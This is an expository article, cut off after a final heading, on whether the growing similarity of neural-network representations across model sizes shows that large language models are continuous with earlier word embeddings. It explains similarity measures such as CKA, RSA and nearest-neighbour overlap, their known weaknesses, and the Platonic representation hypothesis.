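# Does the similarity of representations across model sizes show that large language models are continuous with earlier ones?

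## What is the argument from similar representations to continuity?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, or fragment of a word. The network turns each word into a long list of numbers, called a vector. According to Quanta Magazine, the list has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3. The vector that a model produces for an input at a given layer is its representation of that input. The individual numbers mean little to a human reader, so researchers look at which inputs have vectors that lie close together and which have vectors that lie far apart. Two networks can match in these relations even when their vectors differ in length, and scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1, measure how closely they match.

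Several research groups have reported that models' representations become more similar as the models get larger. This finding bears on an older question, whether large language models do something new in kind or do more thoroughly what smaller and earlier models already did. The argument from similar representations treats the trend as evidence for continuity, the view that later or larger models refine structure that earlier or smaller ones already have. The alternative is a qualitative break, where the later or larger model has a kind of structure that the earlier or smaller one lacks altogether.

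"Representation" is a technical term here, and using it does not imply that the numbers stand for anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without a criterion for what a vector represents, a researcher may mistake a chance correlation for a genuine representation.

### Static embeddings, contextual models and scale

The idea of representing words as vectors is decades old, and in 2013 a team at Google released word2vec. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that in such models a small network learns to predict a word's neighbours from the word, or the word from its neighbours, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The result is a static word embedding, in which each word has the same vector in every sentence. GloVe and fastText also produce static embeddings.

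A fixed vector poorly represents a word with several meanings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "bank" in a sentence about withdrawing money and in another about a swimmer beside a river. A static embedding has the same vector for both, a blend of the financial and geographical meanings. A contextual model, such as BERT or GPT, computes the vector from the surrounding text, so the two uses of "bank" get different vectors.

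A contextual model also has static vectors. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) explains that a transformer, the design behind most current language models, starts with a fixed vector for each entry in its vocabulary. A mechanism called self-attention then mixes in information from the other words, layer after layer. Grindrod and Grindrod sorted the 50,265 fixed vectors of a small model, RoBERTa-base, into 200 clusters. In 67 of these, the entries were clearly related in meaning, such as words for clothing, family relations or parts of the body, so the fixed vectors carry some information about meaning even before self-attention.

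Scale means the size of a model in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models usually also receive more training data and computation, so it is hard to say which of the three caused a change. The step from static to contextual models, however, is not an increase in scale. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested word2vec vectors for three million entries, with 300 numbers each. Those 900 million numbers are more than twice the parameter count of the smallest contextual models in current comparisons.

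### The premises

François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, states the continuity view plainly. Word2vec and large language models rest on the same principle, Chollet writes in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*: tokens that appear together end up close together. Word2vec is the toy version. Some philosophers are sympathetic. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) calls the success of these models a partial vindication of distributional semantics, the research tradition that studies a word's meaning through the company the word keeps. Neither text relies on similarity scores. The scores seem to offer such views a measurement, and the argument that uses them runs as follows:

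1. The representations of language models grow more alike as the models grow in scale.
2. The change is smooth, with no jump or sudden drop.
3. If models beyond a certain size had a kind of structure that smaller ones lack altogether, the difference would disturb the curve.
4. So there is no such break, and larger models refine what smaller ones already have.

The claim that similarity rises comes mainly from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Whether similarity does rise is disputed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises work in which correcting for chance largely removed the trend when similarity was measured with CKA, but not when it was measured with a score that compares only nearest neighbours. Shi,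 Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can make the trend disappear.

The claim that similarity rises smoothly is easier to accept, but it supports continuity less than it seems to, because models' abilities can rise unevenly while similarity rises steadily. Huh and colleagues plotted language models' test results against their similarity to a vision model. Scores on common-sense tests rose in a straight line, while scores on school mathematics followed a curve that the researchers likened to "emergence", the sudden appearance of an ability.

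The premise about disturbance is the weakest, because it is an assumption about the measuring instrument that nobody has established by measuring representations alone. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) gives reasons to doubt it. The paper compares 14 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on reasoning problems, and uses two models of 70 and 72 billion to check some of the results. It splits each network at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. In a separate baseline, untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained networks scored only 0.612. A high score can therefore arise without any learned structure, and the same two models can look alike or unlike depending on which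 layers are compared.

### Three comparisons that the argument runs together

"Models grow more alike" can refer to large models compared with one another, a small model compared with a large one, or a static embedding compared with a contextual model. Most of the evidence for convergence compares large models with one another. In their best-known test, Huh and colleagues sorted 78 vision models into groups by performance and averaged the similarity within each group. The strong models formed a tight cluster and the weak ones were scattered, which they summed up as "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". Because the averages were taken within groups, they don't measure how closely weak models resemble strong ones. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that a model with a million parameters may represent a dog quite differently from one with a billion.

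Another difficulty is that someone who believes there is a break between small and large models would also predict rising agreement among the large ones. Suppose that a new organisation of language appears at ten billion parameters, and that every model above that size acquires the same one. The large models would then resemble one another more closely than the small models do because of the break.

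*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compares models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with the largest of them, Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers recorded how each model's vectors for about a thousand words moved when the prompt changed from a neutral phrase to one that stressed, say, feelings or perception, then measured how closely these movements matched those in the largest model. Using CKA, a measure of similarity, they found that similarity to the largest model correlated at 0.78 with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but at only 0.31 with parameter count, which is too weak to rule out chance. On a second measure, the correlations were 0.81 with MMLU score and 0.67 with parameter count. So even where small models do resemble the largest one, size may not be the reason. Hu and colleagues add that they cannot separate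 the effect of capability from that of training data quality.

In the same study, CKA for about 300 words was much higher between two language models than between a language model and word2vec or GloVe, at every layer. Contextual models can therefore resemble one another but differ as a group from static embeddings, so similarity among them settles little about whether they are continuous with the older embeddings. The gap does not prove a break either, since a cruder version of the same structure would also score lower.

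In *Word Embeddings Revisited*, Freestone and Karmaker Santu (2024) ask whether large language models offer something new, and their introduction begins with word2vec and GloVe. But the "classical" models they test are sentence encoders with under a billion parameters, including SBERT, a descendant of the contextual model BERT. The largest model whose size they state is LLaMA2-7B. They found that SBERT and OpenAI's ADA-002 agreed more closely than any other pair. This is interesting evidence about smaller and larger models, but it has no bearing on whether the fixed word vectors of word2vec and GloVe already held the structure.

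### Three senses of continuity

"Continuous", like "alike", is ambiguous. It can mean that the similarity curve has no jumps. It can also mean that the earlier and later models share structure, in that both represent the same inputs as similar to one another. Or it can mean that the later structure is derivable, so that someone who knew the earlier structure, or the simple statistics behind it, could work out the later one.

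The months of the year are a good example of derivability. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that how often two months occur together in text depends on the interval between them, and proves from this that a word-embedding model will place the twelve months on a circle. The predicted circle matches both word embeddings and the representations inside large language models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) points out that such accounts explain only a static arrangement, whereas a real model transforms the arrangement from layer to layer.

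The circle also shows that the three senses are independent. A small model could have twelve month vectors spaced evenly around it in calendar order.

- **A smooth curve alone.** A series of larger models gives the calendar circle less and less weight and gives more to an unrelated arrangement of equal strength, drawn by lot. If *t* is the share of the new arrangement, CKA with the small model is (1 − *t*)/√((1 − *t*)² + *t*²). It glides from 1 through 0.71 at the halfway point to 0. There is no jump anywhere, yet the last model has nothing in common with the small one, and nobody could have derived it.
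- **Shared structure alone.** A larger model keeps the circle exactly and acquires, in a single step, a second block of numbers of equal strength, recording something that calendar order does not determine. The score falls at once from 1 to 0.71. All the old structure is still there.
- **Derivability alone.** A larger model multiplies each month's position by five, counting January as 0 and going round the circle as often as needed. January now sits between June and August. One line of arithmetic yields the new arrangement from the old, but no month keeps either of its neighbours, and CKA is exactly 0. If the change comes in one step, the curve jumps as well.

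A smooth curve is thus poor evidence for the other two senses, and also poor evidence against novelty. A fluid has properties, such as pressure, that no single molecule has. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a new level of organisation of this sort carries "no requirement for discontinuity". The level is new because a shorter description, in different variables, now predicts how the system behaves.

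### The opposing view

A critic can accept that similarity rises smoothly and still believe in a break, because a larger model may keep all the old structure and add a new kind on top. The design of a transformer makes this plausible, since it starts with fixed vectors and builds contextual ones from them. Karkada and colleagues suggest that language models learn contextual representations and computational circuits "atop" simple co-occurrence statistics. Every model would then share the old structure, which could dominate the similarity score. For example, if a larger model adds to the month circle an unrelated block that contributes a fifth as strongly to the pairwise similarities as the circle does, its CKA with the small model is still 0.98, and few readers of a similarity chart would notice the break.

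Defenders of continuity answer that the addition may itself be built from old material. Chollet describes self-attention as recombining existing vectors, with more weight on those already close to each other. The vector for a river bank is then the old "bank" vector pulled towards "river". This answer works best where word order does not matter. A plain average of word vectors is the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", so a contextual model that separates the two is using more than the average. Chollet also concedes that word2vec offered only simple shifts, such as a single direction from male to female nouns, while large models hold transformations complex enough to be called programs. The two sides mainly disagree about how far recombination can go before it counts as a new kind of structure. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) sides with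 the critics, arguing that distributional semantics is insufficient to explain what these models do.

Evidence can still narrow the disagreement. It would support continuity if researchers could map a small model's representations onto a large one's and find nothing left over that affects the large model's output, or if they could derive the large model's contextual structure from statistics that the small one already captures. It would support a break if researchers found a structure in several large models that was absent in small ones under the same test, and removing it changed the large models' answers. Finding a faint version of that structure in small models would favour continuity.

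Static embeddings should be given the same test. Barenholtz found that they support much of the decoding that others had credited to richer models inside Llama-2. The largest Llama-2 model Barenholtz probed directly had 7 billion parameters. The language models did better than the static embeddings, and Barenholtz leaves open whether their advantage is a finer record of word associations or "something of a different kind".

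A sudden jump in test scores would not show whether large language models are continuous with earlier ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined emergent abilities as those present in large models and absent in smaller ones. Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition as an example, with accuracy of 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. They object that a program that works only once its last part is in place will also improve abruptly, without any new organisation. They ask instead for evidence from inside the network. Their most persuasive example comes from a convolutional network, where a peak in the error coincided with a change in the statistical form of the learned weights, from an exponential spectrum to a scale-free one.

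## How is the similarity of two models' representations measured?

To compare two models' representations, researchers feed both models the same inputs, say a thousand sentences, and record the vector each model produces at a chosen layer. This gives a table of numbers for each model, with one row per sentence and one column per component of the vector. Row 12 belongs to the same sentence in both tables, but column 17 in one table has no particular connection with column 17 in the other, even when the tables are equally wide.

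Training does not fix which column carries which information. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that if one mixes a layer's columns together in any reversible way and builds the reverse operation into the next layer's weights, the network's output does not change. So a difference between animals and vehicles that appears in column 17 of one model may appear in column 803 of another, or be spread across hundreds of columns.

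This is why researchers compare relations among the inputs instead. For *n* inputs, they record how close each pair is within one model in a table with *n* rows and *n* columns. The table's size doesn't depend on the length of the vectors, so they can compare tables from two models directly. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) traces the approach to cognitive neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare kinds of recording that had no units in common.

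### CKA, RSA and nearest-neighbour overlap

Linear CKA starts from dot products. Take the vectors of model A and subtract their average from each, so that the cloud of points has its centre at zero. Call the resulting vector for input *i* xᵢ. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the Gram matrix *K* lists it for every pair of inputs:

Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ

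An entry is large and positive when two inputs lie far out from the centre in the same direction, and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Model B has a Gram matrix *L* of the same size. Linear CKA multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the overall size of the two matrices:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes linear CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. The cosine is 1 when one matrix is a multiple of the other. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a function that can give short distances more weight. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from these and the linear version in most of their experiments, and the linear version became standard.

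Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses distances. For each model, the researcher lists the distance between every pair of inputs, which makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 numbers, and then correlates the two lists:

RSA = correlation(dᵢⱼ in model A, dᵢⱼ in model B), over all pairs with i < j

The usual choice is Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances, from the closest pair to the farthest. The formula does not specify the kind of distance.

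Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses only each input's closest companions. If N_A(i) is the set of the *k* inputs nearest to input *i* in model A, and N_B(i) is the same for model B, then

mKNN = average over all i of (number of inputs in both N_A(i) and N_B(i)) / k

Two unrelated models still share some neighbours by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the expected value of this chance overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1).

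These scores differ in which changes to the cloud of points affect them. With ordinary straight-line distances, rotating, shifting or uniformly enlarging the whole cloud changes none of the three. CKA changes if the cloud stretches more in one direction than in another. RSA with Spearman's correlation is unaffected by any stretching that keeps all the distances in the same order, and mKNN is unaffected by any stretching that leaves each input with the same *k* neighbours. Some studies instead measure distance as one minus the correlation between two vectors' numbers, and rotation can change that distance.

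To see how the scores work, suppose two models represent each of four words with a single number, its position on a line.

| Word | Position in A | Nearest word in A | Position in B | Nearest word in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | dog | 0 | dog |
| dog | 1 | cat | 1 | cat |
| truck | 5 | car | 2.5 | dog |
| car | 6 | truck | 4.5 | truck |

The first step in computing CKA is to subtract each model's average, which is 3 in model A and 2 in model B. The positions become −3, −2, 2 and 3 in A, and −2, −1, 0.5 and 2.5 in B. The Gram matrix entry for cat and dog is (−3) × (−2) = 6 in A and (−2) × (−1) = 2 in B. For cat and car it is −9 in A and −5 in B. Multiplying all sixteen pairs of matching entries and adding the products gives 272.25. The squared entries add up to 676 in A and 132.25 in B, and the square root of 676 × 132.25 is 299. CKA is therefore 272.25/299, or about 0.91.

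RSA compares the six distances in A with the six in B. In the order cat–dog, cat–truck, cat–car, dog–truck, dog–car, truck–car, they are 1, 5, 6, 4, 5, 1 in A and 1, 2.5, 4.5, 1.5, 3.5, 2 in B. Spearman's correlation between the lists, which depends only on the order of the distances, is about 0.88. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which also takes their size into account, is lower, at 0.78.

For mKNN with *k* = 1, three of the four words have the same nearest neighbour in both models. The exception is truck, whose nearest neighbour is car in A and dog in B. The score is 0.75, and the score expected by chance is 1/3. With *k* = 2, the score would be 1, because truck's two nearest neighbours are car and dog in both models. The score expected by chance would then be 2/3.

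CKA is high because both models put the animals at one end and the vehicles at the other. But in model B the truck is closer to the dog than to the car, which most people would consider a mistake, and the CKA of 0.91 does not reflect this. A third model with the words at 0, 10, 21 and 22 has almost the same CKA with A, about 0.92, but every word has the same nearest neighbour as in A, so mKNN is 1. Two small models can therefore be equally similar to a large one by CKA even if only one of them groups the words as the large one does.

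### Measures that fit a map between models

A researcher can also find the rule that best turns one model's vectors into the other's and measure how well it does so, instead of comparing two tables of relations. The result depends on how flexible the rule is allowed to be.

Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. If X and Y are the two centred tables, with one row per input and equal widths, the best rotation leaves a squared distance of

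‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X, and ‖XᵀY‖\* is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which are the strengths of the directions that the two tables share. Researchers usually scale both tables to a total size of 1, and the result then runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2. On a line the only possible moves are to leave the points alone or to flip them, and the distance between models A and B is about 0.09.

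Linear prediction allows any linear map, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. The researcher finds the matrix M that makes YM as close as possible to X and reports the share of the variation in X that it accounts for:

R² = 1 − ‖X − YM‖² / ‖X‖²

Unlike CKA, this measure can give different results in each direction. Predicting A from B can work much better than predicting B from A. Researchers studying continuity can therefore use it to ask whether a large model contains the structure of a small one.

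Suppose a larger model C gives each word two numbers. The first is the word's centred position in model A. The second depends on spelling, and is 2.5 for cat and car, which begin with *c*, and −2.5 for dog and truck. A can be predicted perfectly from C (R² = 1), because C contains everything in A. Predicting C from A gives an R² of only 0.51, because nothing in A helps to predict the spelling number. CKA is 0.72 whichever model comes first. A model that replaced part of A's structure with something else could also score 0.72, so CKA alone cannot distinguish a large model that adds to the small one's structure from one that replaces some of it.

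Linear prediction can overstate how similar two models are. If the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a linear map can usually reproduce any target exactly, even a meaningless one. Researchers therefore need to fit the map on some inputs and test it on others, as *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) does. The map can also amplify a very faint signal, so a high R² shows that the small model's structure can be recovered from the large model, but the large model may not use it.

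Model stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trainable layer. If the hybrid performs about as well as the originals, the late layers can use the first network's representations. Lu and colleagues describe two studies from 2021 that did this with image networks. In one, a single simple connecting layer was enough to match the inner representations of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In the other, networks with identical structure but different kinds of training could be joined in the middle with little loss of performance. Stitching may work in only one direction, since a small model's early layers might work with a large model's late layers but not the reverse. The more capable the trained connector is, the less we can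 infer about the two networks from its success.

### How researchers tested the scores

Before 2019 the leading tool for comparing networks was canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It finds one direction in each model's space so that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search with new directions and averages the correlations. The CCA score stays the same under every reversible linear change to a representation, including uneven stretching. Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should not ignore all of these changes. They proved that any measure that does so gives the same score to all representations that are at least as wide as the number of inputs (assuming that the inputs' vectors are linearly independent). They also observed that networks trained from different starting points develop similar directions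 of large variation, so the amount of variation along each direction is informative. CCA ignores this information, while CKA gives more weight to directions along which the inputs vary more.

To test the measures, they trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network that differed only in their random starting numbers. The fifth layer of one copy should resemble the fifth layer of another more than the fourth or sixth, so a good measure should pair up corresponding layers. Linear CKA did so 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear prediction and between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent for five variants of CCA.

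This result did much to make CKA popular, but it comes from image networks. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten small transformers trained to translate English into German, taking the vectors from four points within each layer, and CKA had no clear lead. At one point, linear CKA matched 95.6 per cent of the layers and the best plain version of CCA matched 87.8 per cent. At another, CKA matched only 73.6 per cent, against 95.2 for CCA. Since today's language models are transformers, the 99.3 per cent figure is a poor guide to how well CKA works on them.

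Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued instead that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, but not to those that make no difference. They took BERT base, which has about 110 million parameters, and deleted directions from its last layer, starting with those along which the inputs varied least. At each step they trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews using the directions that remained. They counted the damage as detectable once, by the measure being tested, the damaged representation was further from the original than two BERTs trained from different random starting points are from each other.

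CKA detected the damage only after 97 per cent of the directions had been removed, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent (guessing would give 50 per cent). Procrustes detected it after about 85 per cent had been removed, with accuracy at 70 per cent, and a weighted form of CCA detected it after about 55 per cent, with accuracy at 75 per cent.

The delay occurs because, when two models share the same directions, CKA weights each direction by the fourth power of the inputs' spread along it, so a direction with ten times the spread of another counts 10,000 times as much. CKA can therefore stay close to 1 as long as the few directions with the largest spread are preserved.

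The weighted form of CCA failed in the opposite way. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs trained from different initializations than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. The measure was more sensitive to random differences between training runs than to the large differences between layers.

In a broader set of tests, Ding and colleagues checked how well each measure's distances tracked differences in what the representations could do. On the deletion test, the rank correlation was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for weighted CCA. When the representations came from different layers, CKA did best, with 0.88 and 0.91 on two tasks. Averages over the language tests were close, at 0.56 for CKA, 0.58 for Procrustes and 0.54 for weighted CCA. None of the measures predicted well how models would handle unusual sentences about antonyms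 or numbers, where the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.24. This last result is the biggest problem for the argument that similar representations show continuity, because two models can represent ordinary sentences similarly and still differ in how they handle harder ones.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can also be too sensitive. They compared a set of vectors with a copy of itself in which some of the points had moved a long way in one direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

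ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/s × √D

Here ρ is the share of the points that did not move, *m* is the average of their original centred vectors, *s* is the average squared length of all the original centred vectors, and *D* is an estimate of how many dimensions the vectors effectively occupy. If car moves far away in the four-word example and the other words don't move, ρ is 3/4, ‖m‖² is 1, *s* is 6.5 and *D* is 1. CKA between model A and its altered copy then falls from 1 towards 0.46, while nearest-neighbour overlap with *k* = 1 falls only to 0.75, however far car moves. With tens of thousands of inputs the drop in CKA can be much larger, and moving a single point far enough can bring it close to zero even though every other point stays where it was.

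They then tried this on an image classifier. They shifted some of the last-layer vectors in a direction that kept them within their class boundaries. CKA quickly fell to about 0, although the same simple classifier could still sort both the original and shifted vectors with over 90 per cent accuracy. They could also retrain a network to have almost any CKA pattern. Retraining one network to make its first and last layers as similar as possible by CKA lowered its accuracy only from 85.9 to 85.4 per cent. In other runs, they made the chart of CKA scores between layers look like a Christmas tree or a sword, and accuracy hardly changed.

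These were deliberate manipulations of small image networks, and Davari and colleagues accept that some of them may not arise in many applications. But outliers also occur naturally, and Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced a block of high CKA scores in large networks to a few dominant inputs. They also found high CKA between the early layers of a properly trained network, a network trained to memorise random labels and an untrained network, even though the filters in those layers looked completely different. They recommend using several measures together and saying which kind of similarity each one captures.

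### Choosing a measure

Later benchmarks support this advice. The largest, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), put 24 measures through six tests on language, image and graph networks. Two of the tests check whether similarity scores track differences in the models' predictions. The other four use models or layers whose similarity should follow a known pattern, for example because some models were trained on true labels and others on random ones. No measure performed best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses the same benchmark to test new measures, likewise describes their performance as "very task-dependent".

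Ranking first for language is a modest achievement. In the detailed results for BERT on film reviews, CKA scores had almost no correlation (−0.06) with differences in accuracy between models. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, CKA scored 0.59 at distinguishing models trained on labels with different amounts of randomness. Jaccard similarity, which is closely related to mKNN and divides the number of neighbours two models share by the number that either model has, scored 0.35. When the models differed in how much they relied on a planted clue to the right answer, Jaccard scored 0.64 and CKA scored 0.38. The largest language model in the benchmark is SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters. Researchers who apply these measures to models with 30 or 70 billion parameters are assuming that the measures behave the same way at those sizes.

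*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) ranked four measures by how clearly they separated families of image models, such as convolutional networks and transformers. Across 35 models, RSA separated the families best, with a score of 3.95, where anything above 2 counts as strong. Procrustes scored 3.03 and linear prediction 2.02. The families looked more alike when a map had more freedom to stretch and mix. But the ranking depends on the assumption that different families should look different, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may sometimes converge. For the same reason, it would be circular to choose a measure for comparing small and large language models because it separates them well.

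The surveys suggest matching the measure to the question. Lu and colleagues recommend CKA for comparing different architectures, CCA for closely related representations, and nearest-neighbour measures when fine distinctions of meaning matter. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* warns that a rise in one score does not show that every aspect of the geometry is converging. Raw scores also need careful interpretation because CKA tends to rise with the width of the vectors and, when researchers report the best match among many layers, with the depth of the networks.

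The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski studied speech models, where acoustics provides a known right answer because each vowel's position can be measured from its two lowest resonances. They used RSA to compare 27 representations in 15 languages with these positions. Trained speech models scored about 0.90, simple sound-frequency features about 0.85, networks with random weights about 0.50, and an image model 0.33. Training therefore appeared to add about 0.05 over the simple features. Changing which vowels were compared, while keeping their number fixed, changed that gain by 0.146 on average, more than twice its size. Changing the number of vowels made almost no difference.

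The measured similarity between language models also depends on the inputs. Wu and Khosla compared 16 models, from encoder models and GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. RSA between models averaged 0.48 across a varied set of sentences and 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form but different words and meanings. They also devised a version of RSA that gives more weight to pairs of sentences that lie close together. On ordinary web text, RSA was about 0.53 over all pairs but about 0.10 when only the very closest pairs counted. The models agreed fairly well on which sentences were far apart and much less on how close the nearest ones were, so most of the disagreement doesn't show up in the overall score.

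## Do models represent things more alike as they grow?

Researchers first used similarity measures to study size in small image classifiers. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They varied only the width, meaning the number of channels in each layer, from a quarter to seven times the standard number. At each width they trained five networks from different random starting weights and measured the distances between the networks' representations with a weighted form of CCA.

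The wide networks were closer to one another than the narrow ones were, and they also classified new photographs more accurately (the correlation between test accuracy and distance was −0.96). Morcos and colleagues had expected wide networks to be more alike. On the "lottery ticket" theory, a large network does well because it is likely to contain a small sub-network that happened to start with good weights. Two large networks are then more likely than two small ones to share such a sub-network.

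Besides size, the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights) also influences how similar representations are. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of a single design with various learning rates. The networks' representations fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates, although all the networks fitted the training data about equally well.

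Morcos and colleagues compared networks only with others of the same width. A year later, Kornblith and colleagues also compared narrow networks with wide ones, all trained on CIFAR-10. As width increased, the similarity between networks of equal width, measured by CKA, approached 1, and it did so at smaller widths in the early layers than in the late ones. Similarity to the widest network also rose, but networks were generally more similar to others of their own width.

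Kornblith and colleagues found that narrow networks were more similar to one another than to the widest network, which doesn't fit the idea that a small network is a noisy copy of a large one. Suppose each narrow network had the wide network's arrangement of the images plus an unrelated pattern of its own, equally strong. Its CKA with the wide network would be 0.71, but its CKA with another narrow network would be only 0.50, because both would contribute noise. The narrow networks presumably share something that the widest one lacks, or lack something that it has, or give different weight to the patterns they have in common with it.

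### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues generalize from observations like these, proposing that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training objectives differ and some learn from images and others from text. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that real objects cast on a wall. In this analogy, the shadows are training data. A photograph of a street and a written description of it are different records of the same events, and a good enough model of either would have to capture those events.

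The hypothesis is therefore that good models are alike because they all approximate the process that generated their data, which is a stronger claim than that they are alike. Huh and colleagues show that, in an idealised world, the similarity of two events in the shared representation would equal their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance.

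They compared 78 vision models using 1,000 photographs of places from the Places-365 dataset. For each pair of models, they computed mKNN with *k* = 10, where chance is about 0.01. They measured competence by training simple classifiers on each model's representations for 19 varied image tasks. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best score among the 78. The strong models that clustered together were those that solved the most tasks.

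This is evidence about competence more than about size. Of the 78 models, 49 were ResNet-18 networks of the same design and size, trained on different images, some of them artificial. Another 12 were ResNet-50 networks, one of which had random weights. Only the 17 vision transformers varied in size, and their training varied too. A weak model in this sample may be weak because it learned from unhelpful images.

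The other main experiment compared vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and treated each image and its caption as the same input. For a picture of a bridge, for example, they found the ten images nearest to it in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. They averaged the language model's vectors over each caption, compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, and kept the highest score.

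The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the largest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters. The better a language model predicted web text, the more it agreed with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also agreed more with the language models. The trend is striking because the language models had learned from text alone. But the agreement was small. The highest score was about 0.16, which means that on average 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with 0.1 by chance. Gröger and colleagues later argued that keeping the best of many layer comparisons inflates such scores.

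Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16 means strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain. The data may account for part of the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score, since a caption omits most of what a picture shows, and some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, are hard to draw. When the researchers used a language model to shorten very detailed image captions, the scores fell.

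Similarity also depended on the type of training. The representations of CLIP, a vision model trained on captioned images, matched those of the language models more closely than the other vision models' did. The match weakened after CLIP was trained further on image classification.

### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why larger models would converge: they learn more tasks, they have more capacity, and they have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. Each could explain why large models represent things alike, but none implies that representations change gradually as models grow.

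The argument from tasks is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that must do more have less room to differ. More training data narrows the options in the same way. Suppose 1,024 representations work for one task, and each further task rules out half of those left. After ten more tasks, only one remains. If each model is equally likely to learn any representation that still works, the chance that two models trained on the same tasks agree doubles with each added task, from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. But a model trained only on the first task has just a 1 in 1,024 chance of having the representation that remains after all eleven.

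Real representations can also be partly alike, and the one that remains may have a lot in common with those ruled out. If so, small models will resemble large ones, but the argument from tasks gives no reason to expect this.

According to the capacity argument, if there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it or come close, while smaller models end up with different approximations. As capacity grows, the approximations can improve suddenly or gradually, depending on the problem. For example, the best constant approximation to the curve *y* = *x*² between −1 and 1 is a flat line at a height of 1/3. Letting the line slope doesn't improve the fit, but adding a squared term gives the exact curve. For the curve *y* = *e*ˣ, every extra term brings the approximation a little closer.

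Huh and colleagues suggest that deep networks tend to find simple fits to the data, and that this tendency grows stronger with size, so large models end up with similar solutions. If so, a model with a billion parameters is unlikely to fit the data in a needlessly complicated way of its own, even though it has the capacity to.

A preference for simplicity that grows steadily can still cause a sudden switch between solutions. Suppose that training in effect minimises errors plus λ times complexity, and that there are two solutions. One makes no errors and has a complexity of 10, while the other makes 2 errors and has a complexity of 5. As λ increases, training switches from the complex solution to the simple one at λ = 0.4.

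The simplicity argument gives some support to continuity, because if the solution that large models share is simple, a small model may have room for it too. The capacity argument works only to the extent that small models lack that room.

### Shared data, tasks and design

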